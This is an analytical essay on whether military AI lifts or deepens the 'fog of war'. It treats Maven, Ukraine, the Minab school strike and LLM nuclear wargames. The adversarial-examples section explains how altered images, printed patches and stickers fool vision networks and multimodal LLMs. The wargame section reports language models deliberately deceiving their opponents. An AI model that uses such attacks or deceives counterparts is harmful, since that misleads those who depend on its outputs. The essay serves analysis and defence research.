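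By calling the regime "emergent" in his title, Huelss also claims that the military is moving towards it, which old examples cannot refute by themselves. The Pentagon's budget requests support this claim. Huelss cites a Bloomberg Government count of $5.2 billion in the 2021 request for research programmes with some AI component, up from $4 billion a year earlier. Later work provides mostly indirect evidence, such as Downey's 2025 argument that developers have long geared AI towards ever more autonomous decision-making. But the direction has changed before, when drones brought armies back to watching pictures after Igloo White.

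### A screen in every case

Maven, Skynet, Lattice and AIP all show their results on a display that a person reads. This could mean that people still look, but only after a machine has searched and selected what they see. The word "post-scopic" is also a problem. Huelss quotes Feldman's definition of a scopic regime, which depends on what makes a sight credible. By that definition, a map that analysts trust because a computer drew it would belong to a new scopic regime rather than a post-scopic one.

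Huelss can answer that people may be able to look at a system's output without being able to check it. Maven's user can inspect the pixels inside a box, but someone who doubts a Skynet score can only open more records, because there was never a scene to look at. The NSA's analysts wrote that they seemed to be on the right track because 21 of the top 500 phones were already under surveillance. They did not point to anything they had seen. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology imagines a future commander who has minutes to choose between two systems that recommend different targets. Neither system explains its reasoning, so the commander can see everything on the screen but can't verify any of it.

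### Who decides under JADC2

Writers on military automation say that people are "in the loop" when they make the decision, "on the loop" when they supervise a machine that makes it, and "out of the loop" when nobody supervises the machine. Huelss writes that JADC2 would use AI to put people on the loop or even out of it "in certain parts". He cites a 2016 chapter by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which may explain the terms but is not evidence of what JADC2 does, because it appeared six years before the Pentagon published its strategy.

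The strategy gives Huelss's argument little direct support. It mentions neither the OODA loop nor a human outside any loop. It merges "decide" with "act" without giving the decision to a machine. The Department of Defense places "the human elements of decision-making" in the "act" stage and wants subordinate commanders to use their own judgement when communications fail.

Huelss could have supported his argument better with a passage he does not quote, in which the Department of Defense expects AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". For example, a commander might give a battery permission in advance to fire on any rocket launcher in a certain area once two kinds of sensor have detected it. He would then have approved an attack on a launcher he has never seen. The soldier who fires may still be free to refuse, and the Department does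 not say in the passage that a machine would fire instead. But the commander would make his judgement before there was any target to look at, and if the battery had only seconds to act, the soldier's judgement may not add much.

### Clausewitz's small part

Huelss takes little from Clausewitz beyond the image of fog, and quotes him only in a footnote. Huelss's argument does not depend on Clausewitz, because he is disputing the promise of total knowledge. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, expects soldiers to have "the power of perfect omniscience" over their area of operations, and Huelss doubts that they will.

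A closer reading of *On War*, however, would have raised a difficulty for Huelss's first step, because Clausewitz thought that visible facts counted for less the higher an officer's rank. A gunner may have based his decisions on what he saw, but a supreme commander seldom did. The Pentagon names the Joint Force Commander as the main beneficiary of JADC2, and generals at that level relied on other people's reports long before computers existed. For them, software replaces a staff officer's summary more than it replaces their own eyes. Huelss could reply that a general can ask a staff officer how he knows and often trace the report back to someone who was there, whereas tracing a Skynet score would lead him to 80 measurements of a phone.

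## Whether AI reduces uncertainty in battle: experiments and wars to 2026

Huelss takes the phrase "algorithmic fog of war" from the technology journalist Will Knight and supports it mainly with laboratory experiments, most from 2013 to 2018, in which researchers fooled image-recognition networks.

### Fooling machine vision

These experiments used adversarial examples, which are images or objects altered so that a vision system misreads them, often in ways people ignore or cannot see. The attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the picture until the network produces the desired label. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), did this to photographs of a dog and several other things. A person could not see the changes, but the network labelled every picture "ostrich". Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data,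 which matters because an army will seldom have a copy of the enemy's software.

Other researchers carried out the attack with physical objects. Brown and colleagues (2017) designed a printed patch that made a network label a banana as a toaster. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car, and their network misclassified the sign in 84.8 percent of the frames. Athalye and colleagues at MIT made a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles.

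Results from later tests were mixed. In 2025 Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded far less often than the earlier papers suggested. One reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to prevent detection in frame after frame. But the underlying weakness remained. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) built the most robust network of its time on a standard set of small pictures, and its accuracy still fell from about 94 percent to about 74 percent under attack. Li and colleagues (2025) made slight digital changes to pictures that caused GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then among OpenAI's leading models, to describe something other than what the pictures showed more than 90 percent of the time.

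Russia seems to have found a cheaper way to confuse computer vision. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A person looking at the same picture can still recognise it.

The Pentagon knew about the problem by 2019, when its research agency DARPA invited proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year programme on defences against adversarial examples. GARD produced public tools, including a test bed called Armory for running attacks against defences and a collection of photographs of adversarial patches. When it ended in 2024, DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD made robustness easier to measure but did not guarantee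 it. DARPA has since started another programme, SABER, to find weaknesses in the US military's battlefield AI by attacking it.

GARD counts against Huelss's statement that such findings have "virtually no platform in governmental-military discourse". He describes GARD himself shortly afterwards, and quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, warning that rivals will poison training data. His complaint is more accurate about the speeches and sales material than about the research budget.

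### Maven against human analysts

In 2024 Katrina Manson reported figures in Bloomberg from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven longest. Its human analysts identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30 percent. These figures cover one class of object and are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how well the software works in late 2026. But they show how much accuracy a detector can lose when the ground looks different from its training pictures.

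A detector worse than a trained analyst can still be useful, because trained analysts never watch most drone video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson tells Hendrix about an early trial in Somalia. The first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the boxes marking detections flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. Later, during a tense live operation, the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Manson says the system remained "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

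The gain in speed is larger. One operator told Manson in 2024 that he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one about every 45 seconds, against 30 an hour without it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported the same year, in *Building the Tech Coalition*, that about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison measures how much work a small staff can do, not how many of the targets they identified correctly.

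### Ukraine and the "transparent battlefield"

Ukraine is the best test so far of the claim that sensors leave armies nowhere to hide. Thousands of cheap drones watch the front, and both sides can strike what they see within minutes. In November 2023 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, told The Economist that each army could see everything the other was doing, and gave this as a reason for the stalemate. Armoured columns that gathered near the front drew fire before they reached it, so both armies began attacking in small groups. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, credits AI software retrained on classified battlefield data with raising the engagement rates of Ukrainian drones.

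On 6 August 2024 Ukraine nevertheless sent thousands of troops across the border into Russia's Kursk region and surprised the defenders. Within a week the Ukrainian commander claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometres. Ukraine had gathered the force in woodland near the border and explained the movements as training or reinforcement against a Russian attack. Many of the soldiers learned the real plan only about a day before the attack. Electronic jamming blinded Russian drones once it began.

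Andrei Gurulyov, a retired general and member of the Russian parliament, said that the military leadership had received a report of the build-up about a month earlier, with signs of a coming attack, and that the answer from above was not to panic. If he is right, Kursk resembles Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. Sensors could detect the troops, but more pictures would not have shown whether they were there to attack or to defend the border.

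The fighting that followed supports the other side of the argument. When Ukraine tried to hold the ground it had taken, Russian drones found and hit vehicles on its main supply road. By mid-March 2025 Russia had recaptured Sudzha, the main town in the area. Ukraine had achieved surprise by attacking quickly from cover, but it could not do the same with supply vehicles that had to use the same road every day.

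### Iran and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. That is about one every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to check each target, since many work at once and armies prepare target files long before a war. Senior officials cited by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Manson reports that the system now includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, as well as computer vision.

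On the first morning, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

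The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the pictures showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Seven years later the military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

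People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes rather than the hours it took in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

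The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead hold people responsible. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, believes a person made the final decision. In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that the investigation was continuing, and Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part.

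Investigators submitted their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Its official source said the release was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress an unclassified version, and in July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, so the account of Maven's part relies on anonymous sources.

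The accounts agree that the record was stale but differ over who should have caught it. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, while its maker says this was not its responsibility. If both reports are accurate, those staff relied on a check that nobody was making.

Outdated records can contribute to deadly strikes even without AI. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his officers had mislocated their intended target and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions have often led to civilian casualties, and that AI that replicates existing tasks can make this kind of error faster.

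Minab is still the best case for Huelss's worry about displays that give an operator no reason to doubt them. Someone who looked closely at a recent picture of the site could have seen a school, but Semafor points out that reviewers with old information had little reason to suspect an error unless they compared new pictures with earlier ones. Software can make that comparison, and a program that checked every target file against recent imagery could have flagged the error in 2026. Promoters of connected data can also cite the analyst's 2019 note, which a better network would have delivered. Minab therefore counts against the way the United States used Maven more than against the idea that AI could reduce this kind of error.

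Finding targets also did not let Washington predict how Iran would respond. Strikes had hit 13,000 targets after a month, and in July Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Thirty years earlier, Watts had included "mismatches between ends and means" in his list of frictions.

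### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

A wargame can isolate the problem of reading an opponent's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time.

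Payne added accidents to represent the fog of war. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew. The opponent saw an attack that went further than announced, just as it would have if the announcement had been a lie. In one example, a model gave two possible explanations for a mismatch between an opponent's signals and actions, deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". A player that reasons this way will tend to mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

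More intelligence would not fully solve this. A side that had an accident can say so, but a side that attacked deliberately would also gain by claiming an accident. Suspicion was also justified, because the models did try to deceive each other. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced their level of violence.

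How a model played without a deadline was also a poor guide to how it played with one. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won 75 percent of those with deadlines, while Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines. These 21 games between models that have since been replaced cannot show how governments would act, but they do show that software able to reason at length about an opponent can still be hard for that opponent to predict.

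### Where the positions disagree

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work expect that armies "will have great difficulty hiding from or surprising one another". The war in Ukraine gives them a good deal of support on detecting forces, as Khafji did for Owens. Kursk counts against their claim about surprise, because an army can find a force without knowing what it will do.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help the side that hides, for example by planning deceptions and running decoys that produce convincing signatures. A searcher then has to examine more false targets for each real one. In June 2025 Ukraine drove drones deep into Russia inside wooden cabins on ordinary lorries, and launched them at bombers on their airfields. Any camera on the road could have recorded the lorries, but it was hard to know which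 of many thousands carried drones. Geist's argument can hold even if AI is highly capable, because hiders and searchers can both use better software. Nobody has yet shown which side will gain more.

Csernatoni, who is mainly concerned with reports, argues that AI produces fog through too much information, whereas the old fog came from too little. That is unfair to Clausewitz, who complained of a flood of contradictory and false reports. Her point about time is better. In Gaza, she writes, Israeli analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a system that scored Palestinian men as possible militants. Another system, Gospel, produced 200 recommendations for infrastructure targets in under two weeks, where officers might have produced 50 in a year. The pace increased roughly a hundredfold without a matching increase in checking.

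The hurry is partly a choice, though. Commanders could use the hours software saves to check each target more carefully, and Csernatoni wants European armies to keep some targeting slow for this reason. She accepts that speed is sometimes necessary, as when Israel's command systems assign a battery to intercept an incoming missile and an officer who waited would lose the chance to fire.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) explains why decisions can remain as hard as before even when AI makes analysis easier. They treat AI as a tool for prediction, by which they mean using data to fill in missing information. When prediction becomes easier, the things it depends on become more valuable, including good data and judgement, which they define as deciding what outcomes are worth and which errors are tolerable. Minab fits their point about data almost exactly. They also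 expect AI to do best at routine tasks with plentiful, stable data, but this reflects the systems of 2022 more closely than today's, because general-purpose models now handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Their point about judgement depends less on the technology, because a government still has to decide whether to accept a model's estimate of how many civilian deaths a target would justify.

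Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen's argument depends much more on what AI could not do when they wrote. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2024), they argue that command requires abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation, and that AI based on statistical patterns cannot do it. The models in Payne's games did it repeatedly. The one that weighed deception against poor impulse control was choosing between explanations for what it had seen. It may have chosen badly, but human commanders do too. Hunter and Bowen make a stronger point when they stress that war is a contest with an opponent who adapts. For example, a better model of Iraq's behaviour before the Osirak raid would have pointed to the kind of site that Iraq stopped using afterwards.
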